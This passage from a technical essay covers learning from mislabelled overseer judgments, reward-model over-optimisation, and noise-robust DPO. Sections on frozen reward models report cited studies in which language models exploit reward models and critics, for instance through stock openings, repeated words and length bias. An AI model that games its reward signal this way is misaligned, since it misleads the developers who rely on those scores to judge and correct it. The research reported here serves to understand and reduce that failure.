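In their experiments, peer loss often did better than the corrected loss, even though the corrected loss used the true flip rates. On a balanced version of the Splice dataset, with ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.2, accuracy was 90.1% with peer loss, 83.2% with the corrected loss and 71.4% for a neural network with no correction. Peer loss did worse than the corrected loss on an unbalanced diabetes dataset with both rates at 0.4, where their accuracies were 65.1% and 68.5%.

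Peer loss in effect minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rate on good drafts and the error rate on bad ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) uses the fact that the balanced error has the same minimiser on noisy labels as on true ones. The same is true of the probability of ranking a random bad draft above a random good one. A developer who wants to minimise either measure doesn't need to know the flip rates. Minimising the total number of mistakes requires some knowledge of the flip rates or of the share of good drafts.

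### What a wrong estimate costs

Random flips average out over many rounds, but an error in the assumed rates is the same in every round. Suppose the learner's estimate of ρ₊ − ρ₋ is off by e. Then α is off by e/2, and every charge is biased by that amount for or against sending. Converting to true losses means dividing by (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2, so the bias can add up to

e × T/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

mistakes over T rounds. The noise factor appears here too, but now it multiplies a term that grows in proportion to T. With the error of 0.055 from the small trusted sample, the extra term is at most about 910 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, similar to the regret bound of 858. After a million rounds it is about 91,000, while the regret bound has grown only to about 8,600. The real damage may be much smaller, since the bias only affects choices between policies that are nearly as good as each other. To keep the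 term from dominating, the developer could have experts check a fixed share of drafts throughout the deployment. The error in the estimate would then fall like 1/√t, and the total bias would grow like √T.

Under symmetric noise, a wrong estimate of ρ does no harm to a learner that counts errors. If the true rate is 0.2 and the learner assumes 0.3, its corrected loss averages 1.25 for a true error and −0.25 for a success, instead of 1 and 0. The ranking of policies stays the same. A wrong estimate can do harm when the learner minimises a surrogate loss. If the true rate is 0.4 and the learner assumes 0.3, the corrected loss is on average what an uncorrected learner would see at a flip rate of 0.25. Long and Servedio's result applies to any flip rate above zero, so a partial correction doesn't rule out the failure it describes.

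Natarajan and colleagues tested how much wrong rates matter in practice. They flipped labels in six standard datasets symmetrically at rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and gave the algorithms rates that were wrong by 0.1 to 0.4. The algorithms were the corrected logistic loss, trained on a fixed dataset, and three online learners, which used the hinge, Huber and logistic losses. Accuracy fell as the assumed rates got worse, but it usually stayed close to what the correct rates gave. They conclude that the methods are fairly robust. But the two true rates were equal in every run. When both assumed rates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, their difference is still correct and the threshold doesn't move, so such runs are an easy test. The experiments don't show how well the methods would do when an overseer errs mostly in one direction and the developer believes the errors are balanced.

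## What if some items are mislabelled more often than others?

If the flip rate is the same for every draft, the gap between two policies shrinks by the same factor on each one, so the better policy still looks better. Most overseers probably mislabel some drafts more often than others. The gaps then shrink by different factors, and a learner that uses the raw labels can keep choosing the worse policy for ever, even if every flip rate is below 1/2.

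### A worse policy that looks better

Suppose half of the drafts in the running example are clear, with a flip rate ρ of 0.05, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 0.45. Policy A misjudges 30% of the hard drafts and none of the clear ones. Policy B misjudges 10% of the clear drafts and none of the hard ones. As before, the observed error rate is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × the true error rate, so the multiplier 1 − 2ρ is 0.9 for clear drafts and 0.1 for hard ones.

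| Error rate | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, clear drafts | 0 | 0.10 |
| True, hard drafts | 0.30 | 0 |
| True, all drafts | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Observed, clear drafts | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Observed, hard drafts | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Observed, all drafts | 0.265 | 0.295 |

B truly makes 0.10 fewer mistakes per round than A. But the flips shrink A's disadvantage on hard drafts from 0.30 to 0.03, and B's disadvantage on clear drafts only from 0.10 to 0.09. Averaged over the two halves, A looks better by 0.03. After 10,000 rounds, A has about 300 fewer observed errors than B, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 45. Over a million rounds, following A leads to 100,000 more true mistakes than following B.

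Correcting every loss with the average flip rate, 0.25, gives estimated error rates of 0.03 for A and 0.09 for B, which are still in the wrong order. If the learner can't tell clear drafts from hard ones, no other method will help either. The two policies disagree on 20% of drafts, and the labels match A on 57.5% of those. The labels would have the same statistics if A were right in every disagreement and the overseer flipped 42.5% of the labels on those drafts and 22.5% of the rest, in which case A would be the better policy.

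If each draft's flip rate is known, the learner can use it to correct that draft's loss. An observed error then counts as a loss of 1.06 on a clear draft and 5.5 on a hard one, and an observed success counts as −0.06 or −4.5. These estimates are right on average, and the proof for Hedge still works if the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ)² replaces the single value. That average is 50.6 here, so the regret bound is about 7.1 times the bound for correct labels. Nearly all of the increase comes from the hard drafts, but a learner that ignored them would favour A, which is the better policy on the clear drafts but not overall.

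### Flip rates that change every round

Resler and Mansour study a harsher case, in which nature draws a new flip rate each round, uniformly between 0 and 1/2. Some of these rates are so close to 1/2 that the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is infinite, and the bound above becomes useless. If the learner sees the rates, it can discard the noisiest labels. The algorithm, EW-Threshold, works as follows:

1. It picks a policy with Hedge, as before.
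2. If 1 − 2ρ is at least a threshold θ, it computes the corrected loss with that round's flip rate.
3. Otherwise it records a loss of zero for every policy, which leaves their relative weights unchanged.

With learning rate η, its regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/θ + θT

The first two terms come from the usual proof, because discarding the noisiest labels brings the average of the squared factor below 1/θ. The third allows one extra mistake for each discarded label. Setting θ = ((ln K)/T)^(1/3) and η = θ² makes the three terms equal, so the bound becomes 3T^(2/3)(ln K)^(1/3). For 100 policies, the table compares this bound with the one for a constant flip rate of 0.25, the average of the varying rates.

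| Rounds (T) | Discards labels with ρ above | Share discarded | Bound, varying rates | Bound, constant ρ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.461 | 7.7% | 2,317 | 858 |
| 100,000 | 0.482 | 3.6% | 10,753 | 2,714 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.492 | 1.7% | 49,911 | 8,584 |

The average regret still falls toward zero, but more slowly, and noise no longer raises it by only a constant factor. Under bandit feedback the bound is larger by a factor of K^(1/3), or 4.6 for 100 policies, so it gives no useful limit at 10,000 rounds and still allows 23% extra mistakes at a million.

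No algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) regret in this setting. In the proof, an adversary sees each round's flip rate before choosing the losses. When the label is reliable, the adversary gives every policy the same loss. The best policy beats the others only in rounds where the flip rate is close to 1/2. Something similar could happen without an adversary if the policies agree on easy drafts and differ on hard ones.

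If the learner can't see the rates, its regret can grow in proportion to T. Resler and Mansour show this with two policies, each with its own flip rate. The better one errs a quarter of the time, whatever the flip rate. The worse one is right whenever its flip rate is below 1/4 and wrong whenever it is above, so it errs half the time. The better policy's observed error rate is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. When the worse policy is right, its average flip rate is 1/8, so it appears to err 1/8 of the time. When it is wrong, its average flip rate is 3/8, so it appears to err 5/8 of the time. These also average to 3/8, so the learner can only guess between the two policies, and its regret is at least T/8, or 125,000 in a million rounds.

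The failure occurs only when the flip rates are related to the policies' errors. If the rates are independent of the losses, a learner that doesn't see the rates faces ordinary symmetric noise at the average rate. The raw labels are then good enough, and the last column of the table applies. So an overseer whose attention wanders at random does much less harm than one who is unreliable on exactly the drafts where the policies differ.

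### How a very good policy limits the damage

A learner that trusts raw labels in effect gives an error on a draft with flip rate ρ a weight of 1 − 2ρ. A policy that is always right still looks best in the long run, as it does when good and bad drafts have unequal flip rates. Wu and colleagues point out that the bound on total mistakes when such a policy exists therefore still holds if the rates are unknown and vary, provided they stay below a known cap, which replaces ρ in the formula.

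The damage is also limited when the best policy is nearly always right. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) restates a theorem by Aritra Ghosh and colleagues that holds for any set of policies and any flip rates up to a maximum ρ_max below 1/2. The policy with the fewest expected disagreements with the noisy labels has a true error rate at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times that of the best policy, because every weight lies between 1 − 2ρ_max and 1. In the example with policies A and B, the theorem allows an error rate of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and A's is 0.15. If the best policy erred on only 0.1% of drafts, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. More data doesn't remove the damage unless the best policy is perfect, because the theorem's bound multiplies the best policy's error rate, whereas a regret bound adds a term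 that becomes negligible per round.

Wu and colleagues also allow unknown flip rates that come arbitrarily close to 1/2. Suppose two policies always disagree, one of them is always right, and the learner follows whichever has agreed with more labels so far. A label with flip rate ρ adds 1 − 2ρ to the right policy's lead on average. If the rates over T rounds are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 and the noisiest labels come first, round j adds about j/T. After n rounds the average lead is about n²/(2T) labels, while its random variation is about √n. The average lead overtakes the random variation when n is about (2T)^(2/3), which is roughly 740 rounds out of 10,000, or 16,000 out of a million.

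Their general theorem gives the same T^(2/3) growth, up to logarithmic factors, for any finite set of policies, and they prove that no learner can do better in general. Not knowing the rates therefore leaves the growth at T^(2/3) when one policy is always right, but raises it from T^(2/3) to T when there is no such policy.

### Richer models

The two-policy learner fails partly because it can choose only between A and B. A third policy that followed A on clear drafts and B on hard ones would make no errors, and the learner would find it even with the raw labels.

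Menon and colleagues prove a general version for batch learning. As before, p is the chance that a draft is acceptable, given what the model can observe. If the flip rate depends only on the draft and not on its true label, then

chance of approval − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(p − 1/2)

Both sides have the same sign, so the best decision for each draft is the same with noisy labels as with true ones. A model's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best possible rule. The excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times the excess error on noisy labels. This is the familiar noise factor, set by the draft most likely to be mislabelled, and training doesn't require knowing any of the mislabelling rates. However, the result compares the model with the best of all possible rules. Menon and colleagues note that within a restricted class, such as linear models, the best choice on noisy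 labels is generally not the best on true ones, unless the class contains the best possible rule.

The result also holds only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A developer who is more concerned to avoid bad answers might send a draft only if p exceeds 0.8. By the same formula, the learner should then require a 77% chance of approval for clear drafts but only 53% for hard ones, so it must be able to tell which drafts are hard. The balanced error has the same problem, although under class-conditional noise it can be used without knowing the error rates.

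If the overseer mislabels drafts more often the closer p is to 1/2, and the flip rate doesn't depend on the true label, the chance of approval rises with p. Ranking drafts by their chance of approval therefore ranks them correctly. Menon and colleagues use this with the Isotron, which alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a rising curve from scores to approval probabilities. They tested it on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for images near the dividing line. With 16% of labels flipped, the Isotron and ordinary linear regression both reached about 99% accuracy. With 39% flipped, the Isotron reached 88% and regression reached 83%.

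### When the errors follow appearances

An overseer's errors can depend on both the draft and its true label, for example if a bad draft is more likely to be approved when it looks good. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, extend the guarantee to this case. They require the ratio

(ρ₊ − ρ₋) / [(2p − 1)(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)]

to stay below some a < 1 for every draft, where ρ₊ and ρ₋ may now vary from draft to draft. The noise factor, based on the largest sum of the two rates, is then multiplied by 1/(1 − a). With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1 throughout, and drafts that all have p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, a is 0.42 and the total factor is 2.9 instead of 1.7. The condition fails for drafts with p between 0.5 and 0.67, the same drafts that the shifted threshold made the learner withhold.

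Some errors of this kind help. Suppose a draft has probability p = 0.55 of being good, and the overseer approves it 24% of the time if it is bad and rejects it 16% of the time if it is good. The chance of approval is then 0.55 × 0.84 + 0.45 × 0.24 = 0.57. The best decision is to send such drafts, and the noisy labels favour sending 57% of the time, compared with 55% for the true labels. The overseer judges by the draft's appearance, which is all the model can see, so the overseer's labels vary less by chance than the true labels do.

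Cannings and colleagues calculate the effect for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide by majority vote among the most similar labelled examples. Suppose that near p = 1/2 the flip rates are 0.2 − 0.8(p − 1/2) for good drafts and 0.2 + 0.8(p − 1/2) for bad ones, which gives the 16% and 24% above. With five features and a large dataset, the excess error under their formula is 74% of its value with correct labels, compared with 157% if the flip rate were a constant 0.2. They describe this as the first formal result showing that label noise can help classification, but it relies on noise that shifts labels toward the right decision.

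### Pairwise preferences

Overseers often compare two answers instead of marking one good or bad. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952. It gives each answer a quality r, and the overseer prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

We can read this as a model of random error. The true label is the answer with the higher quality, and if the gap in quality is d, the overseer picks the wrong answer with probability ρ = 1/(1 + e^d). Errors are therefore most common when the two answers are close in quality and very rare when the gap is large.

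Suppose a learner assigns a policy a loss of 1 whenever its pick differs from the overseer's. The average loss is then 1 − 2ρ higher for picking the worse answer than for picking the better one. The raw choices estimate this difference, which is the better answer's winning margin: the share of comparisons it wins minus the share it loses.

| Quality gap d | Flip rate ρ | Average extra charge for the worse answer | Charge per unit of quality lost |
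| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Near-ties are a serious problem if every wrong pick counts the same, because their flip rates approach 1/2 and no constant bound on regret holds. They matter little when the aim is quality, since picking the worse of two nearly equal answers loses almost nothing. For a small quality gap d, the penalty for a wrong pick is about d/2, so the raw choices weight mistakes almost in proportion to the quality lost.

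Large gaps cause the trouble, because the charge can never exceed 1. A gap of 6 loses six times as much quality as a gap of 1, but the charge is only about twice as large. Suppose half of all pairs have a gap of 6 and half have a gap of 1. Policy A picks the worse answer in 10% of the large-gap pairs, and policy B does so in 30% of the small-gap pairs. Over 10,000 rounds, A loses 3,000 units of quality and B loses 1,500, but A's extra charges come to about 500 and B's to about 690. The learner therefore chooses A, even though it loses twice as much quality. If no gap exceeds 1, the charge per unit of quality varies by only 8%, so the learner can choose the worse policy only when the two are nearly as good as each other.

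The learner can undo the compression by fitting the qualities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that the better answer wins is exactly the gap d. A model that scores each answer and minimises the logistic loss on the difference between scores will therefore recover the true gaps, given enough data and a model class that contains them. It needs no separate estimate of the flip rates, because the gap determines the rate. Menon and colleagues make the same observation about single labels. If a linear score z determines the true labels and the flip rate is 1/(1 + e^|z|), the noisy labels follow a logistic regression model exactly. The logistic loss failed on raw labels in Long and Servedio's example because the overseer mislabelled the clear case as often as the borderline ones, whereas an overseer with Bradley–Terry noise rarely mislabels clear cases.

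Large gaps remain hard to measure. At a gap of 6, the worse answer wins about once in 400 comparisons. In 100 comparisons of the same pair, there is a 78% chance that it never wins, and the data are then consistent with any large gap. Estimating this gap directly takes about 80 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap of 1 with the same precision. If two intermediate answers divide the gap into three steps of 2, comparing neighbours takes only about a fifth as many comparisons in total as the direct estimate.

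The recovered gaps are also sensitive to errors that don't depend on the gap. Suppose the overseer follows the Bradley–Terry model but then records the wrong choice 2% of the time. The better answer can't win more than 98% of comparisons, so no estimated gap can exceed 3.9, however large the true one. A gap of 6 is estimated as 3.8, while a gap of 1 is still estimated as 0.95. If the learner knows the 2% rate, it can include that rate in the model, as with any constant flip rate. Otherwise the estimates are compressed again, mainly for the pairs in which a wrong choice loses the most quality.

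## Why must each judgment be fresh?

Both regret proofs work only if the newest flip did not affect the learner's current weights. A fresh label meets this condition because its error is independent of everything the learner has done so far. But labels are expensive, so developers often reuse judgments.

### Training on the same labels again

At ρ = 0.2, the corrected loss is −1/3 when a decision matches the observed label and 4/3 when it doesn't. Suppose a flexible model makes many passes over the same 10,000 labelled drafts, until it reproduces every label. Its average corrected loss is −1/3, which would imply a negative error rate. But it misjudges the roughly 2,000 drafts whose labels are wrong, so its true error rate is about 20%. If the overseer labelled the same drafts again with new, independent flips, the model's average corrected loss would be about 0.2, matching its true error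 rate. The correction fails on the old labels because the model's decisions depend on the errors in them.

Neural networks do memorise wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with some labels changed at random. As the networks reproduced more of the wrong labels, their predictions carried more information about errors in the training labels, but almost none about errors in noisy labels drawn afresh for the test images.

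Stopping training early can help, but it is not a dependable substitute for fresh labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers. At first the models answered even the mislabelled problems correctly, with nearly 100% accuracy by step 4,000, and only later memorised the wrong answers. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models fitted the wrong labels first on arithmetic tasks when every update used the whole dataset.

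The 100 fixed policies of the running example can't memorise anything, but reusing labels still hurts. After many passes over the same 10,000 labels, Hedge settles on the policy with the lowest corrected total. By the concentration inequality used earlier for adaptive inputs, that policy makes on average at most 253 more true mistakes per pass than the best one. Over 100 passes with the old labels, the total excess can reach about 25,300, whereas the bound for a million fresh labels is 7,153.

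### Errors that the overseer repeats

Asking the overseer again doesn't always produce a fresh label. A reviewer who clicked the wrong button will probably click the right one next time, but one who believes something false will make the same mistake each time. A deterministic program will also return the same verdict each time.

In the earlier case, users ask one question repeatedly and always get the same draft. If the overseer errs independently each time with probability ρ = 0.2, a learner that follows the majority of the labels makes about 1.4 mistakes in total. If the overseer always repeats its first verdict, that verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the learner is then wrong in every later round. This averages about 2,000 mistakes over 10,000 rounds. Both overseers mislabel 20% of drafts, so a developer who measured only this flip rate couldn't tell them apart.

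The difference disappears if no draft recurs. But in practice a model treats similar drafts alike, so an overseer who misjudges every draft that involves one false belief has much the same effect as one who repeats a single error.

### The best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and an overseer scores each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The developer picks the answer with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The chance that the largest error is below x is Φ(x)¹⁶, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x, so its median is 1.72 and its mean is 1.77. The chosen answer's score therefore overstates its quality by about 1.8 on average, even though each error had a mean of zero before the choice.

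| Answers compared | Average error of the top score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the overseer scores the winner a second time, with a new independent error, the second score is right on average. The choice depended only on the first set of errors, so the new error averages zero. The developer has to discard the first score, because averaging the two would keep half the bias.

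The bias is largest when all the answers are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for candidates that accumulate scores over time, that real differences in quality can only reduce the bias. If the true qualities of the 16 answers also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the winner looks 2.5 better than average but is actually 1.25 better. Choosing by noisy score is then worthwhile, but less so than the scores suggest.

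The same thing happens with flipped labels. If all 16 drafts are bad and ρ = 0.2, the chance that the overseer approves at least one is 97%. If the learner sends an approved draft and reuses that approval as the label, it records a corrected loss of −1/3, when the true loss is 1. The correction is built for labels that are wrong 20% of the time, but this approval is certainly wrong. A second, independent label would give a corrected loss that averages 1, which is the true loss.

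Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In runs with 16 items that started from a competent instruction, four per task, measured gains averaged 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

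Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that had played no part in the selection removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. When Hu and Tang accepted a rewrite only if it also won on a second half of the items, the loops ended 1.6 points lower than the simple ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The loops with this second check reused both halves in every generation, so the second judgment was fresh only at the start.

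A second judgment also does not correct an error that both judgments share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example without random error where a model of the wrong form predicts past data accurately but greatly overestimates the value of the option it recommends. Using one part of the data to choose an option and another to check it does not remove the error.

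### Reward models that developers fit once

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer. They then train a language model to produce answers that score higher. If developers fit the reward model only once, its errors stay fixed. It gives the same answer the same score every time, so querying it a million times adds no fresh judgment. Training against it resembles picking the best of 16 on a far larger scale, because the language model drifts toward answers that the reward model overrates.

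Another problem would remain even with unlimited labels on the answers used to fit the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model too simple to match the raters exactly can only be the best approximation on those answers. As the language model changes, it writes different answers, for which another approximation would be better.

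Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. They tracked KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. True reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then fell, even though the score kept rising. This decline is called over-optimisation.

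Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a fixed set of comparisons can support. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the true gain is at most

σ√(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Picking the best of 16 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8. Once the divergence passes the logarithm, further training can't raise this ceiling, and extra comparisons raise it slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

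The limit also holds for noisy labels. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels once and kept them fixed, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The best achievable gain still grew roughly like √(ln M). A frozen reward model is therefore useful up to a point, but the theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance and don't collect new ones on the answers that training produces.

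### Frozen against refreshed

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, made the most direct comparison between keeping one reward model and refreshing it. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, and trained a small language model against much smaller reward models. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers and fitted a new reward model. True reward stayed positive with the refreshed reward models, but with the first reward model alone it turned negative once KL divergence passed about 200.

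The best version combined the preferences from all rounds, so part of its advantage came from having more data. But a version that used only the newest preferences also avoided the collapse, which suggests that fresh preferences mattered too. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was the safest choice, because a model that had over-optimised was hard to repair.

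*Cooper* (2025) shows a similar contrast in mathematics. With a static reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as the reward jumped nearly to its maximum. Accuracy reached 58.05% with a reward model updated during training.

Updating a reward model doesn't help much if the new data contain no new judgments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model and a story-writing model against frozen reward models. Reward kept rising, but the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story-writing model's fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

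They then retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs aimed at the habits they had found, and froze it again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, mostly because of different habits. However, a program built those pairs and chose the preferred answers partly by their scores under the old reward model. The experiment shows that one round of targeted repairs isn't enough, but it doesn't test continual relabelling by people.

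Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, collected new simulated choices after every batch of 64 prompts and updated both models each time. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their system performed as well as one whose reward model was fitted once to 200,000. Freshness can't account for the whole gain, because the system also selected informative comparisons and added a small positive amount to every training signal. Without that addition, online training eventually collapsed even with fresh labels.

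Frozen scores can take a while to go bad. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic (a model that estimates whether an answer will turn out correct) ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well after 310 training steps as at the start. But runs that trained on its continuous score declined later, as the language model exploited the critic's remaining length bias.

### When the errors have no finite variance

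Fresh errors with a mean of zero can still be too large for the regret proofs, which require the average square of the corrected loss to be finite. With flips it always is, but with numerical scores it may not be. Suppose the chance that a score's error exceeds x falls like x^(−1.5). The error can then have a mean of zero, but its variance is infinite. The largest of 16 such errors is typically around 6, and the largest of 1,600 is around 137. For standard normal errors, the largest averages only 1.8 and 3.4 respectively.

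*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies a bandit learner whose rewards can take extreme values. The learner can achieve regret of the usual order if the rewards have finite variance and it doesn't rely on ordinary averages, which one huge reward can badly distort. For example, it can split its observations into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages.

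Higher regret is unavoidable when rewards can have infinite variance. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if only the average of |reward|^m is known to be bounded, for some m between 1 and 2, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of T^(1/m) after T rounds. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after a million rounds is 0.001 at m = 2, 0.01 at m = 1.5 and 0.28 at m = 1.1.

Extreme errors also undermine a common safeguard in RLHF, a penalty proportional to KL divergence that is meant to keep the language model close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement.

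With the x^(−1.5) errors above, about one answer in a billion has an error over a million. A policy that produces such an answer once in every 100,000 raises its average score by about 30, while its KL divergence is below 0.0001. The other 99,999 answers are as good as before, so true quality hardly changes. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average score by at most about 0.013.

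Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. The highest-scoring inputs they could construct were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Bounding the reward also prevents this failure, and a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is already bounded.

One suspected cause of over-optimisation in practice is that errors depend on quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Errors that only average zero at every quality level don't guarantee this. In one example, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get errors with standard deviation 2, and all others get exact scores. Almost every answer that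 scores above 6 is then a mediocre one with a large positive error. A fresh score would usually be much lower, because the new error would again average zero.

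## Does the constant factor hold when language models are trained?

The regret bounds cover linear models and choices among fixed policies. Training a language model fits neither case, but developers can still use corrected losses or rewards. Researchers have tried this in preference training, where an overseer compares pairs of answers, and in reinforcement learning, where a checker marks the model's own answers right or wrong.

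### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages of RLHF in one step. It starts from the objective that RLHF usually maximises, the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises this objective gives answer a a probability of

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β)

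Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the difference in reward between answers a and b is

z = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the overseer prefers a to b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO therefore trains the language model to minimise the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), where a is the answer the overseer marked as better. The language model serves as its own reward model.

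Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that a random error reverses each recorded preference with known probability ρ. The error comes on top of the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model, which they count as part of the true preferences. Reversing a pair changes the sign of z, so the corrected loss is again the logistic loss plus a linear term:

[(1 − ρ) ln(1 + e^(−z)) − ρ ln(1 + e^z)]/(1 − 2ρ) = ln(1 + e^(−z)) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ)

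They call training on this loss robust DPO. An older method, conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses

(1 − ρ) ln(1 + e^(−z)) + ρ ln(1 + e^z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)) + ρz

The corrected loss subtracts the term for the reversed pair and divides by 1 − 2ρ, while the conservative loss adds that term and doesn't divide. As the right-hand sides show, they adjust the ordinary loss in opposite directions. Conservative DPO only smooths the labels, treating each one as correct with probability 1 − ρ. On labels that already contain flips at rate ρ, its average loss equals that of plain DPO at the higher flip rate 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.48 when ρ = 0.4.

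The table shows the effect at ρ = 0.4 for a pair in which the overseer truly prefers the first answer 90% of the time. The second column gives the push of one label on z when z = 0, and the third gives the value of z where a sufficiently flexible model would settle.

| Training method | Push from one label | Final z | Predicted preference for the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, correct labels | 0.5 | 2.20 | 90% |
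| DPO, flipped labels | 0.5 | 0.32 | 58% |
| Conservative DPO, flipped labels | 0.1 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Robust DPO, flipped labels | 2.5 | 2.20 | 90% |

Robust DPO's updates are five times as large as plain DPO's, and a wrong label produces an equally large update in the wrong direction. With 40% of labels flipped, its average update is 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5, the same as with correct labels. The other two methods still move the model towards the better answer, but by much less.

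A developer could also keep the loss unchanged and include the flips in the model of the overseer, by minimising −ln[(1 − ρ)/(1 + e^(−z)) + ρ/(1 + e^z)]. The resulting loss has its minimum in the right place, because in the example the model of the overseer predicts an observed preference of 58% exactly when z = 2.20. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, but only its value is. Its drawback is that it isn't convex in z.

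### What the theorem covers

For robust DPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward falls short of the optimal policy's by an amount of order

(1/(1 − 2ρ)) √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of adjustable weights. This is the familiar noise factor. The theorem assumes that:

- the policy is log-linear, so that the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising constant, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a network
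- the starting model's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature
- true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and flips are independent with a known rate.

If the collected pairs leave some combination of features untested, the bound gains a term that shrinks only like 1/n^(1/4).

This result is offline, meaning the developer collects all n pairs from the starting model before training begins. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that gathers new labels as it acts, but the shortfall does shrink at the same rate as average regret per round.

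The bound may be very loose in absolute terms because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the policy's scores. This constant is about 57 if β times the largest permitted score is 1, and about 3,000 if it is 2. For neural networks, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound only the error in the weights, and their bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. So the noise factor is proved for training the last layer but not the whole network.

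### Flipped preferences in practice

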